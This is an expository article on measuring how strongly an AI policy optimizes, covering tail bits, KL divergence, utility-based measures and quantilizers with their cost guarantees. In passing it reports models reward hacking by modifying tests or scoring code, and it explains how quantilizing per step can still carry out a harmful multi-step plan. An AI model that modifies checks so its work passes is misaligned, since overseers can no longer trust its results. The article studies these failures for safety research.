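# Measuring how strongly an AI policy optimizes by where its choices fall in a reference distribution

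## What is measured and what it takes

The optimization strength of an AI system is the degree to which its choices concentrate on the options that rank highest by some standard. Researchers can assess it by comparing the system's choices with those of a reference, such as the pretrained model it was built from or a population of people facing the same decision, and calculating how unusual the system's choices would be if they had come from the reference. They use this indirect method because a trained neural network contains no readable statement of its goals or of how strongly it pursues them.

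### Maximizers and satisficers

Decision theory describes two idealized agents that a real one might resemble. A maximizer takes the best available option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economists' version has complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve the resulting optimization problem. A satisficer goes through its options and stops at the first one that meets a preset threshold, called its aspiration level.

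Herbert Simon, the economist who named satisficing, had human limits in mind. One of his examples was chess, where calculating the best move exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so players must choose their moves some other way. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), described satisficing as a trade in which the modeller gives up the optimum so that the model can include more of the real world with a reasonable amount of computation.

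AI safety researchers applied this pair of agents to a different worry, about a system with spare computing power and a goal that leaves something out. In *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jessica Taylor imagines a maximizer whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with nothing in it about market crashes. If causing a crash is the most profitable strategy, the maximizer causes one. A satisficer with a modest target might reach it by ordinary trading, and the gap in its goal would never matter. Arguments that AI will carry badly specified goals to extremes therefore depend on an assumption about how strongly the AI optimizes, and people who disagree about that assumption will disagree about the danger even if they agree about the goal.

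*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in language models. Developers cannot train directly on what they want, so they train on a proxy score, a measurable stand-in. Early in training, a higher proxy score goes along with better work. Strong optimization then pushes the system towards kinds of output that were rare when the developers fitted the proxy. The proxy is least reliable on such outputs, and superficial features come to dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways selecting on a proxy can go wrong and suggests that, roughly speaking, they begin to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. If that is right, a graded measure would be more useful than a verdict of "maximizer" or "satisficer".

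The danger depends on more than optimization strength. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. This proxy ranks every output correctly, so using it to choose the best of ever more outputs does no systematic harm. A low measured strength also wouldn't prove a system safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* (2022) proves that, within its formal setting, a statistical tendency towards power-seeking extends to satisficers and to some quantilizers, agents that draw at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference distribution.

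A trained network could resemble either of the two idealized agents, even though its training procedure is an optimizer. Training moves the network's weights towards higher scores for a limited time, on a limited set of tasks, and the behavior the network learns may or may not include a search for the best option.

Checking that behaviour moves in the right direction does not show how strongly a policy optimizes either. Simon made this point against economists who took downward-sloping demand curves as a sign that consumers maximize. Under many decision rules, some quite irrational, people tend to buy less of a good when its price rises, because the higher price reduces what they can afford.

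The evidence from AI systems is similarly loose. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) had language models choose among rooms that held letters on different themes, and attached coins to some of the choices. The models did not always choose the most coins. The paper acknowledges that it is not obvious what significance coins have for a model, so a model that passes up coins may be a mild optimizer of coins or a strong optimizer of something else. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models at the time sometimes raised their scores on software tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. That looks like hard optimization, but one exploit does not show whether the model searched through many alternatives to find it or tried it first.

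### Policy, score and reference

To turn such impressions into a measurement, a researcher has to fix a policy, a score and a reference policy.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that turns an input into an action. A chess program is a policy, and so is a shopper with settled habits. A language model is a policy whose input is a prompt and whose action is a text. For the same prompt, it can produce many texts, each with its own probability.

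The score ranks actions from worse to better. Without it, "optimizes strongly" has no meaning, because every choice is the best possible one by some standard. Rank-based measures need only the order of the actions, so doubling every score doesn't affect them. This helps because the scores in common use are often hard to compare. Many come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and its scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) replaces each reward with the probability that a fresh answer from the same language model would score lower, which lies between 0 and 1 for every prompt.

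The reference policy defines which choices count as ordinary. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an early proposal, had the same structure. It required a preference ordering, which serves as the score, and a measure over the possible outcomes, which describes how probable each would be without an optimizer. For a language model, the obvious reference is an earlier version of the same model. Wahi notes that a model of the usual design gives some positive probability to every text its vocabulary and settings allow, so the comparison is almost always defined. Many of those probabilities are so small, however, that the text would not appear in any practical number of samples.

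### From base model to reward training

Developers build a language model in stages, and the model from each stage can serve as a reference. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which plausibly continues any text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions. Further training, typically on examples of requests and good replies, turns it into an instruct model, which treats a request as something to carry out.

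Reward training goes further and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model that developers fit to people's judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, it comes from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program or a checker for a mathematical answer. In practice, the stages don't always follow this order, since many instruct models have already had some training on human feedback. In the human-feedback method that Wang and colleagues describe, developers maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training therefore already includes a comparison with a reference, which discourages the model from moving far from it.

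A developer can also raise the score without changing the weights. In best-of-*n* sampling, the developer draws *n* independent answers from a model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. With *n* equal to one, this is the original model. Larger *n* brings higher scores with diminishing returns, and in the limit the procedure returns the highest-scoring answer the model can give. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives the usual warning that, when scores are imperfect, increasing *n* past some point selects answers that the reward model rates higher but that are actually worse.

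*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows mathematically that best-of-*n* and reward training both re-weight the reference model's distribution, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. Unlike in reward training, an experimenter sets the strength of best-of-*n* by hand, which gives a policy of known strength against which to check any proposed measure.

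### A program faster than 990 others

Suppose a coding model writes a program to solve a problem. The score is the program's speed on a fixed set of inputs, except that any program that gives wrong results ranks below every program that gives right ones. The reference is the base model from which the developer made the coding model. An experimenter samples 1,000 programs for the same problem from the base model, times them, and finds that the coding model's program beats 990 of them.

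Ten of the 1,000 reference programs are at least as good as the new program, so its tail probability, the chance that a draw from the reference scores at least as well, is about 0.01. The negative base-2 logarithm of 0.01 is about 6.6, so the program has about 6.6 tail bits. Each further bit halves the probability. An action just inside the top half of the reference has 1 bit, one just inside the top quarter has 2, and one that only 1 in 1,024 draws would match or beat has 10.

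An engineer could match the coding model's result here, on average, by drawing about a hundred programs from the base model and keeping the fastest (best-of-*n* sampling), which would take an afternoon at most. Matching a twenty-bit result would take about a million draws. One fast program is weak evidence about the policy that wrote it, because the base model writes a program this good once in every hundred attempts. The evidence would be much stronger if the coding model did so on nearly every attempt.

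Researchers already rank generated programs in almost this way, using programs written by people as the reference. The benchmark *ECCO* (2024) reports a runtime percentile, the share of user-submitted programs for the same problem that run more slowly than the model's. Subtracting that share from one gives the tail probability. In *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025), programs by OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini had an average runtime percentile of 63 among submissions to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A program at exactly that percentile would be in the top 37 per cent, which is 1.4 tail bits. Generated code has looked worse when compared with one fast expert solution per problem. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites EffiBench, a test of 42 models on LeetCode problems, in which generated code generally ran slower than the expert's.

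In the made-up example, the score depends on which reference programs the experimenter counts. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 give wrong results and the experimenter leaves them out. If ten of the remaining 500 are at least as fast as the new program, it is in the top 2 per cent and scores 5.6 bits, one bit less than before, although the program itself has not changed. Running times also vary from one run to the next, so programs close to the cut-off may change rank when the experimenter times them again. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) warns that a benchmark may fail to reveal faster code if the differences it records are unreliable.

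### Two measures and two questions

Tail bits measure how high an action falls in the reference's ranking. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's whole distribution has moved from the reference's. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each output to the reference's.

The formula for KL divergence doesn't include a score. If the coding model had only changed how it names variables, its divergence from the base model could be large even though its programs ran no faster. Interpreting the divergence as optimization strength therefore requires a separate score and evidence that the model's choices shifted toward higher scores.

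Both measures raise two questions. The first is whether they distinguish mild from strong optimization, reliably giving a lower reading to a policy that settles for a good enough result than to one that pushes for an extreme one. The second is how to choose the reference. The same program could rank differently against the base model, the instruct model and a group of professional programmers, so the experimenter has to justify the choice before the reading means anything.

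## Tail probability as a measure of optimization

Tail bits began as what Yudkowsky called optimization power. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he calculated the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. Good results are often far rarer than one in a trillion among random ones (his example was shuffling the letters of a book until they make a play as good as Shakespeare's), so he took the base-2 logarithm of one over this share, which gives a number of bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post that reviews the idea, gives an example with eight outcomes. If an agent achieves the second best, the share is two in eight, which is 2 bits. The best outcome has 3 bits and the worst has none.

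Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely and fails when there are infinitely many. The 2023 post therefore weights each outcome by its probability under a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Using this distribution as the reference gives the tail bits defined earlier.

A commenter on the post applies this version to a robot that tidies a room. The owner thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, so when the robot leaves it tidy, that counts as 11 bits of optimization. The owner may already know what the robot will do, because the bits come from comparing the room with the same room without the robot. An experimenter could make that comparison without referring to beliefs, by setting up the same mess many times with and without the robot.

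A randomized policy can reach different outcomes, so the post averages their tail bits, weighting each outcome by the probability that the policy reaches it. If the reference distribution has eight equally likely outcomes, a policy that reaches the best outcome half the time and the second best the other half averages 2.5 bits.

### The reference does not average zero

If the score is continuous, so that ties never happen, the reference measured against itself averages 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, rather than zero. This baseline is the same whatever the score and whatever the reference. A draw from the reference lands in the reference's top 1 per cent one time in a hundred, and in its top fraction *t* with probability *t*. Its tail probability is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of −ln *t* over that interval is exactly 1.

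Half of the reference's draws have at least 1 bit, a quarter have at least 2, an eighth have at least 3, and so on. The whole bits therefore average 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and the fractional bits add an average of 0.44, for a total of 1.44.

A coding model that averages 1.44 tail bits against its base model is optimizing speed no harder than the base model, which also averages 1.44. A policy that always took the worst action would score 0, only 1.44 bits lower, so tail bits are a poor measure of policies that do worse than the reference. The 1.44-bit baseline causes the most trouble when someone adds scores across tasks. Over ten independent tasks, the reference's own tail bits will total about 14.4. Treating that total as a single tail probability would imply that a result this good had one chance in 22,000, even though it is typical for the reference.

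An experimenter can subtract the 1.44-bit baseline from an average only if the scores were converted to bits before averaging. Averaging percentile ranks and then converting to bits gives a baseline of 1 bit, because the reference's average rank is the 50th percentile. The 1.4 bits for o1-mini's LeetCode programs was calculated this way, so it is above its baseline, although comparing it with 1.44 would wrongly suggest no optimization.

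Ties and repeated outcomes lower the baseline. With eight equally likely outcomes in strict order, the reference averages 1.09 bits against itself. With a pass-or-fail test that the reference passes half the time, it averages 0.5 bits. The baseline for the tidy room is about 0.005 bits. Because 1.44 bits is only the maximum baseline, an experimenter using a coarse score has to calculate the baseline from the reference's actual results.

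### Order without size

The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely under the reference distribution, the middle one gets 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes this as unsatisfactory, since an agent that just misses the best outcome seems to have achieved more than one that barely beats the worst.

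The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives an example in which the loss of information changes which policy ranks higher. Three outcomes score 0, 3 and 4, and the reference reaches each a third of the time. A steady policy always gets the 3, and a gambling policy gets the 0 half the time and the 4 half the time. The steady policy has the higher average score, 3 against 2, but the gambling policy has more tail bits on average, 0.79 against 0.58. The reference itself averages a score of 2.33 and 0.72 bits, so the steady policy has a higher score than the reference but fewer bits, and the gambling policy has a lower score but more bits.

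Whether that is a fault depends on what the measure is for. A researcher worried about extreme choices may want the measure to rate the gambler higher, since it reaches the top outcome more often than the reference does. The measure will mislead a researcher who wants to know how well a policy scores. One reader of the sequel defended rarity as the measure, noting that a menial job pays more than a successful armed robbery but the robbery is harder to pull off, and asked why the robbery should count as less optimization. Someone replied, accepting the point but suggesting that people may only want to credit useful optimization.

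Order-only measures have a further problem on tasks with many steps. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks can't be averaged over the steps, and that an order alone only allows picking out one of them, such as the worst or the median. Tail bits partly avoid this problem. They can be averaged because the reference distribution turns each rank into a probability, but they depend on having that distribution as a baseline.

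### Attempts to restore the sizes

To use the sizes, a measure needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose choices between gambles meet some weak conditions of rationality. The units and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a measure of optimization should not depend on them.

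*Towards Measures of Optimisation* begins by replacing the share of probability with a share of utility, the fraction of the reference's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example with scores of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, which is 0.81 bits. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it changes the fraction to 14/37 and the measure to 1.40 bits. A proposal adapted from Alex Altair, which divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the reference's expected utility, also changes when a constant is added to every utility.

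The post's next version of the measure counts every utility from the worst outcome, so that adding a constant to the utilities or changing their unit doesn't affect the result. But the worst outcome may be one that can never occur. According to the post, adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility would push the measure as low as one likes.

The formula, which the sequel writes out in full, is also sensitive to imaginary outcomes, but in a different way. Adding an impossible outcome of −1,000 to the example raises the best outcome's reading from 0.81 to 1.58 bits, almost exactly its ordinary tail bits. Measured from −1,000, the real outcomes are all about equally good, so the reading depends almost entirely on their order. The repair also fails in the case that prompted it. The worst of three outcomes adds nothing to the total above the minimum, so the middle and best outcomes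 make up all of that total, and the middle outcome reads 0 bits wherever it lies between the other two.

John Wentworth's approach uses coding theory to measure optimization in bits. It turns utilities into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability (before scaling the total to one). Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average length of a message that reports the outcome, in a code designed for that distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds that the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

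### The impossibility result

After these failures, *Optimisation Measures* tries to settle what a utility-based measure could be. It lists seven requirements:

- The measure changes smoothly as the policy, the reference or the utilities change.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- It is zero when the policy's expected utility equals the reference's.
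- It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
- For a random mixture of two policies, it is the same mixture of their two readings.
- It is "interesting and not weird", which the post leaves informal.

The post proves that a measure meets the first six requirements if and only if it is the policy's expected utility, in some choice of units, with the reference scoring zero. The mixture requirement forces the measure to be an average of some number attached to each outcome. Since the measure must also rise with expected utility, these averages rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the numbers must then be the same utilities, up to a choice of units and zero point. The fourth requirement sets the zero at the reference. One reader suggested measuring the gain in expected utility in standard deviations of the reference, which is a measure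 of this kind.

A measure like that is well behaved but adds little information beyond expected utility. The post calls its result "moderately strong evidence" that the seventh requirement must fail, which is a weaker claim than the "impossibility" in its full title. The scale can depend on the reference and the utilities, and nobody has ruled out a choice of scale that would make the measure informative.

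Of the first six requirements, tail bits meet the two about units and the one about mixtures, and fail the other three. First, they jump when an outcome just below the achieved one rises to tie with it, because that outcome's whole probability joins the tail at once. Second, the example of the steady policy and the gambler shows that they violate the requirement linking the measure to expected utility. Third, only a policy that always ends up with the worst outcome scores zero.

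Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the mixture requirement instead. His measure is the size, in KL divergence, of the smallest change to the reference that would do at least as well as the policy in expected utility. This divergence averages over the reference's outcomes rather than the policy's. If the policy does worse than the reference, the measure is negative, and its magnitude is the size of the smallest change to the policy that would raise it to the reference's expected utility. A policy that changes the distribution of outcomes a lot for a small gain scores low, because a smaller change would have achieved the same gain.

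| Measure | Always gets the 3 | Gets 0 or 4, half the time each | The reference itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Tail bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Bits from share of utility above the worst | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Garrabrant's measure, in bits | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0 |

Garrabrant's measure gets the signs right here, but, awkwardly, it is infinite for a policy that always reaches the single best outcome. This is because the only distribution that does as well gives zero probability to other outcomes that are possible under the reference distribution. The tidying robot's score would go from 11 bits to infinity.

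### Ranking a whole policy

Yudkowsky's post also mentions ranking plans by expected utility and measuring how improbable so high a value would be among all possible plans. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) builds a definition of this form into a larger theory of agents that reason about their own place in the physical world. Leaving that theory aside, an agent's "physicalist intelligence" is minus the logarithm of the probability that a whole policy drawn from a baseline mixture has an expected loss at least as low as the agent's. Loss is a score for which lower is better, and its expectation is taken over a prior, a probability distribution over what the world might be like. For both the prior and the mixture, Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors, which favour whatever a short program can describe.

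Averaging now comes before ranking, so the steady policy correctly ranks above the gambling one. The ranking still doesn't show how far apart two policies are. The baseline is still 1 nat, the average for a policy drawn from the mixture if there are no ties.

The method is hard to use in practice because it needs many policies, whereas ordinary tail bits need many samples from one policy. A researcher could rank a coding model's average speed among those of 32 other models, but ranking first gives only about 5 bits, and measuring more would require more models. Simplicity priors offer an endless supply of policies in theory, but almost all of the simple ones are useless at writing programs.

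### Luck, ease and restraint

All of these rank-based measures record how rare a result is under some reference distribution. A result may be rare because the policy strongly optimizes for the score, or for other reasons.

Someone who wins a lottery with odds of one in eight million scores 23 bits relative to other ticket holders, despite doing nothing that the losers didn't do. Averaging over the policy removes the luck, because buying a ticket scores 23 bits once in eight million tries and nothing otherwise, an average of about three millionths of a bit. But estimating that average requires many tries, and people tend to notice results because they are unusual. The best of a thousand ordinary draws from a reference distribution typically scores about 10 bits, so a researcher who reads a thousand transcripts and reports the most striking one will find something that looks heavily optimized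 even if nothing was.

Yudkowsky held that a highly optimized result is strong evidence of an optimizer, because it would be so surprising without one. A reader of his post objected that this is the mistake people make with p-values. The evidence also depends on how likely the result would be with an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. A lottery win is no evidence of skill, since no one believes in skilled ticket buyers. A high reading also doesn't show that the policy was pursuing the score being measured. A model that prefers short programs may write fast ones by accident, and an experimenter can give any string of thirty coin flips 30 bits by choosing the ordering after seeing the result.

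Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet pressing the first appears to be an enormous feat of optimization. The commenter also notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and concludes that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Giving the reference policy the same two buttons resolves part of the puzzle. If it presses one at random, choosing the best world scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0. When an AI system has a powerful tool, the reference should therefore have it too. Otherwise the measurement mixes the strength of the policy with the strength of the tool.

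Even then, tail bits don't measure effort, and Yudkowsky didn't intend them to. He replied to a similar objection that effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. Once programmers had built the chess computer Deep Blue, each further win took no effort from them, although the machine still had to search for its moves in every game. Measuring effort requires a different quantity. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) compares the resources a random walk would use to reach a goal with those used by the organism that reached it, and takes the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Two organisms that used different amounts of resources to reach the same goal would differ on that scale but have identical tail bits.

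Restraint is the hardest of these to see, and it matters most for detecting mild optimization. The tidying robot gets 11 bits for a tidy room. A robot that tidied the room, then locked the door and posted guards to keep it tidy forever, would also get 11 bits, because "tidy" is the highest possible score.

A finer score doesn't solve the problem. A weak maximizer that can draw only 100 programs from the base model and keeps the fastest averages 7.5 tail bits. So does a strong satisficer that could draw a million but stops at the first program in the base model's top 1.5 per cent, usually after fewer than 70 draws. Over many problems their scores would be distributed somewhat differently, since the satisficer never returns a program below its threshold and the maximizer does so about one time in five. But a careful maximizer could also avoid returning programs below a threshold, and a single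 average doesn't show the difference. A better test is to change how many programs they can draw. With a limit of 1,000 draws, the maximizer's average rises to 10.8 bits, while the satisficer's stays at 7.5.

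## Quantilizers and the guarantee they give

The satisficer that draws programs from a base model and stops at the first one in the top 1.5 per cent is a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor described quantilizers in 2015 as a way to get useful work out of an AI system whose goal is incomplete. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under the reference. When the reference consists of the actions people would take in the same situation, MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

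Suppose *q* is 0.01 and a base model writes the fastest program with probability 0.004, the second fastest with probability 0.003 and the third fastest with probability 0.01. The quantilizer divides each probability by 0.01, starting with the fastest program. That program gets 40 per cent and the second gets 30 per cent. The third would get 100 per cent, but only 30 per cent is left, so it gets that. Every slower program gets nothing.

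At *q* = 1 the quantilizer is the reference. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the reference can take. If no scores tie, a 0.01-quantilizer averages about 8.1 tail bits. Of these, 6.6 come from being in the top 1 per cent, and the usual 1.44 come from landing at a random place within it.

### Why the cost grows by at most 1/*q*

Taylor's guarantee concerns harm that the score leaves out. Each action has a harm value of zero or more, and the guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which actions have high values.

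Write *R(a)* for the probability that the reference takes action *a*, and *Q(a)* for the probability that the quantilizer does. The ratio between them is exactly 1/*q* for actions above the cut-off, at most 1/*q* for the action at the cut-off, and zero for the rest. So for every action:

*Q(a)* ≤ *R(a)* / *q*

Because no cost is negative, the inequality still holds after we multiply both sides by the action's cost and add up over all actions. The left side is then the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is the reference's expected cost divided by *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

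The same bound applies to the probability of an accident, which is the expected cost when every action that causes the accident has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0. If the base model writes a program that deletes the user's files once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. It reaches that rate only if all the file-deleting programs are among the fastest 1 per cent. The rate stays at one in a million if deleting files is unrelated to speed, and falls to zero if none of the fastest 1 per cent delete files.

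The score determines which actions make up the top fraction, but the proof doesn't use it, so the bound holds for any ranking, even a badly mistaken one. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI system with the goal of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A flawed score might rank that plan first, but if the people whose actions make up the reference distribution almost never try it, a quantilizer will rarely try it either.

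### In what sense the guarantee is the best possible

To keep the expected cost within 100 times the reference's, whatever the costs turn out to be, a policy must have a density ratio of at most 100 for every action. If it took some action 101 times as often as the reference, and all the cost lay on that action, the expected cost would be 101 times the reference's. Limiting the expected cost for all possible costs is therefore equivalent to capping every density ratio.

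The policy with the highest expected score under that cap is the 0.01-quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. In general, the *q*-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any policy whose expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the reference's for every non-negative cost.

Best-of-100 sampling has the same cap as a 0.01-quantilizer. It can choose a program only if that program is among its 100 draws, and the chance of that is at most 100 times the program's probability under the reference. But it averages 7.5 tail bits, compared with 8.1 for the quantilizer, because more than a third of the time none of its draws comes from the top 1 per cent.

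The result is about the worst case, so a developer who knows something about where the costs lie can do better, for instance by rejecting any program that touches the user's files. A policy that takes an action the reference never takes has no bound on its cost, since that action could have any cost without affecting the reference's average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this to methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. If actions vary continuously, as the forces on a robot's joints do, every exact action has a reference probability of zero, so these methods have no guarantee.

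### Safe on average, and harmful in one direction only

The bound is a multiple of the reference's expected cost, so it is useful only if that cost is small. If one in fifty of the base model's programs deletes files, a 0.01-quantilizer might choose such a program every time. Relying on the bound therefore requires separate evidence that the particular reference is safe enough.

A good reference distribution does help with the standard worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI notes that a quantilizer is less likely to do this if handing the task to a maximizer would be bizarre under the reference distribution. But if one person in a thousand would hand the task over, a 0.01-quantilizer could still do so 10 per cent of the time.

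The proof also requires that costs are never negative, so the score may leave out harms but not benefits. Carey drops this requirement. He splits an action's true value into the score and a hidden part, and assumes only that the hidden part averages no worse than −*k* under the reference. If the hidden part is never positive, a *q*-quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. If hidden benefits can be as large as *c*, the guarantee falls by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

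Suppose the reference's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and its hidden harm averages 1. The reference's average true value is then at least 50 − 1 = 49. A 0.14-quantilizer draws from scores between 86 and 100, which average 93, and loses at most 1/0.14, or about 7, to hidden harm. The table gives each policy's lowest possible average true value under different assumptions about the hidden harm.

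| Hidden part of the value | Reference itself | 0.14-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without limit, no benefit | 49 | 86 | no guarantee |
| Harm up to 80, benefit without limit | 49 | 13 | 20 |
| Harm and benefit both without limit | 49 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In the first row, 0.14 is close to the best choice of *q*. A smaller *q* would increase the score only a little but increase the possible harm a lot. If the reference's hidden harm averaged 50 instead of 1, the best choice would be *q* = 1, which means just imitating the reference distribution.

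In the second row, the quantilizer does worst of the three, because every action in its top 14 per cent might carry the full harm of 80 while benefits elsewhere keep the reference's average at −1. Carey proves that in this situation nothing can guarantee more than the better of the two extremes, imitation and maximization. If the worst possible harm were 10 instead of 80, the maximizer would do best, with a guaranteed 90.

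In the third row, the only option left is to imitate the reference. Any policy that differs from the reference takes some action more often and another less often. If the first action did huge harm and the second did enough good to offset it under the reference, the reference's average would be unchanged but the policy's would be very bad. MIRI reports that Taylor had already shown a version of this problem, in which quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If ordinary decisions have large remote effects, good and bad, that cancel out on average, a quantilizer may keep the bad effects and lose the good ones.

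So the guarantee suits narrow tasks best. A program that sorts a list may do unexpected damage, but it is hard to see how it could do enormous unexpected good. The one-sided assumption is much less plausible for an AI system that acts freely in the world over a long period.

### One choice or many

The guarantee covers a single choice. Over repeated choices the ratios multiply, so an agent that quantilizes at *q* = 0.1 on each of ten independent steps may carry out a particular ten-step plan up to ten billion times as often as the reference. If a harmful plan needs an action at each step that the reference takes one time in ten, the reference completes the plan once in ten billion attempts, but the agent could complete it every time without exceeding its limit on any step.

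Even a very mild limit on each step doesn't prevent this if there are enough steps. For example, if a trading program buys or sells one share every minute and its reference is a coin toss, neither choice can be more than twice as likely as under the reference. Yet over a million minutes, the pattern of purchases and sales could encode any computer program a million bits long. The same arithmetic applies to language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. Quantilizing each token at *q* = 0.9 can make a thousand-token text up to about 6 × 10^45 times as likely as under the reference.

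The remedy is to rank whole plans and choose once among them, which lowers the score somewhat. Suppose an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and winning that amount, and the reference names numbers at random. If the agent quantilizes each game separately at *q* = 0.125, it wins 1.88 in total on average, and a particular pair of numbers can be up to 64 times as likely as under the reference. If it quantilizes the two games together at 0.125, a pair can be at most 8 times as likely, and the average winnings are 1.67.

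Ranking each step separately is harmless if the total cost is the sum of separate costs from each step. Each step's expected cost then grows by at most a factor of 1/*q*, and so does the total. A trading program that pays slightly too much for each share has costs of this kind. Ranking steps separately is dangerous when harm arises only from a combination of steps, as in a plan, and people worry about capable AI systems making such plans. For such a system, the guarantee has to cover the choice of an entire policy.

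### An optimizer with a few bits

Critics have objected that a *q*-quantilizer is no better than a perfect optimizer that can output only about log2(1/*q*) bits. They argue that if a narrow output channel isn't enough to make an optimizer safe, quantilizing isn't enough either.

Suppose the optimizer has a long list of random draws from the reference distribution and may send only the position of one entry. It has to go through about 1/*q* entries to find one in the top fraction *q*, and writing that entry's position takes about log2(1/*q*) bits. An optimizer with 6.6 bits therefore does about as well as a 0.01-quantilizer.

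The other half needs a reference that writes computer programs by tossing coins, so that each *n*-bit program has a probability of about 2^−*n*. The best *n*-bit program then makes up at least that share of the reference, so a quantilizer with *q* = 2^−*n* picks only programs that are at least as good. Together, the two halves make the quantilizer and the optimizer equivalent to within a few bits.

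The first half of the objection is right, but less damaging than it sounds. An optimizer that can only choose among 100 fresh draws from the reference has the same cap on its density ratios as best-of-100, for the same reason. The cap holds even if the optimizer is trying to do harm. Limiting the output in this way therefore gives the quantilizer's guarantee.

The second half of the objection fails for the references Taylor had in mind. A harmful program 30 bits long has about one chance in a billion of appearing among random programs, but it may be far rarer among human actions. The objection to quantilizing is therefore strong when the reference is random programs but weak when it is human behaviour.

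### Two readings of "behaves like a quantilizer"

A researcher who reports that a trained policy behaves like a 0.5-quantilizer could mean two things. On the rank reading, the policy's outputs always fall in the top half of the reference's ranking. On the ratio reading, the policy never produces an output more than twice as often as the reference does. A real 0.5-quantilizer meets both descriptions, but another policy can meet one and badly fail the other.

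Suppose a policy always gives the same answer, which scores just above the reference's median and which the reference gives once in a trillion attempts. On the rank reading, this policy behaves like a 0.5-quantilizer, and its tail reading is about 1 bit. On the ratio reading, a 0.5-quantilizer is at most twice as likely as the reference to give any answer, but this policy is a trillion times as likely to give this one. If the answer contains a hidden flaw, the policy always causes harm that the reference almost never causes. Taylor's guarantee depends only on the ratios, so it gives no protection here.

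The reverse failure is harmless but uninformative. The base model has a density ratio of 1 against itself for every output, so it satisfies the ratio reading for every *q*, even though its outputs can fall anywhere in the ranking.

Apart from ties, only a quantilizer satisfies both readings at the same *q*. If all the policy's outputs lie in the top fraction *q*, they have a total probability of *q* under the reference. The ratio of an output's policy probability to its reference probability can't exceed 1/*q*, so the policy's probabilities add up to 1 only if that ratio is exactly 1/*q* for every output in the top fraction.

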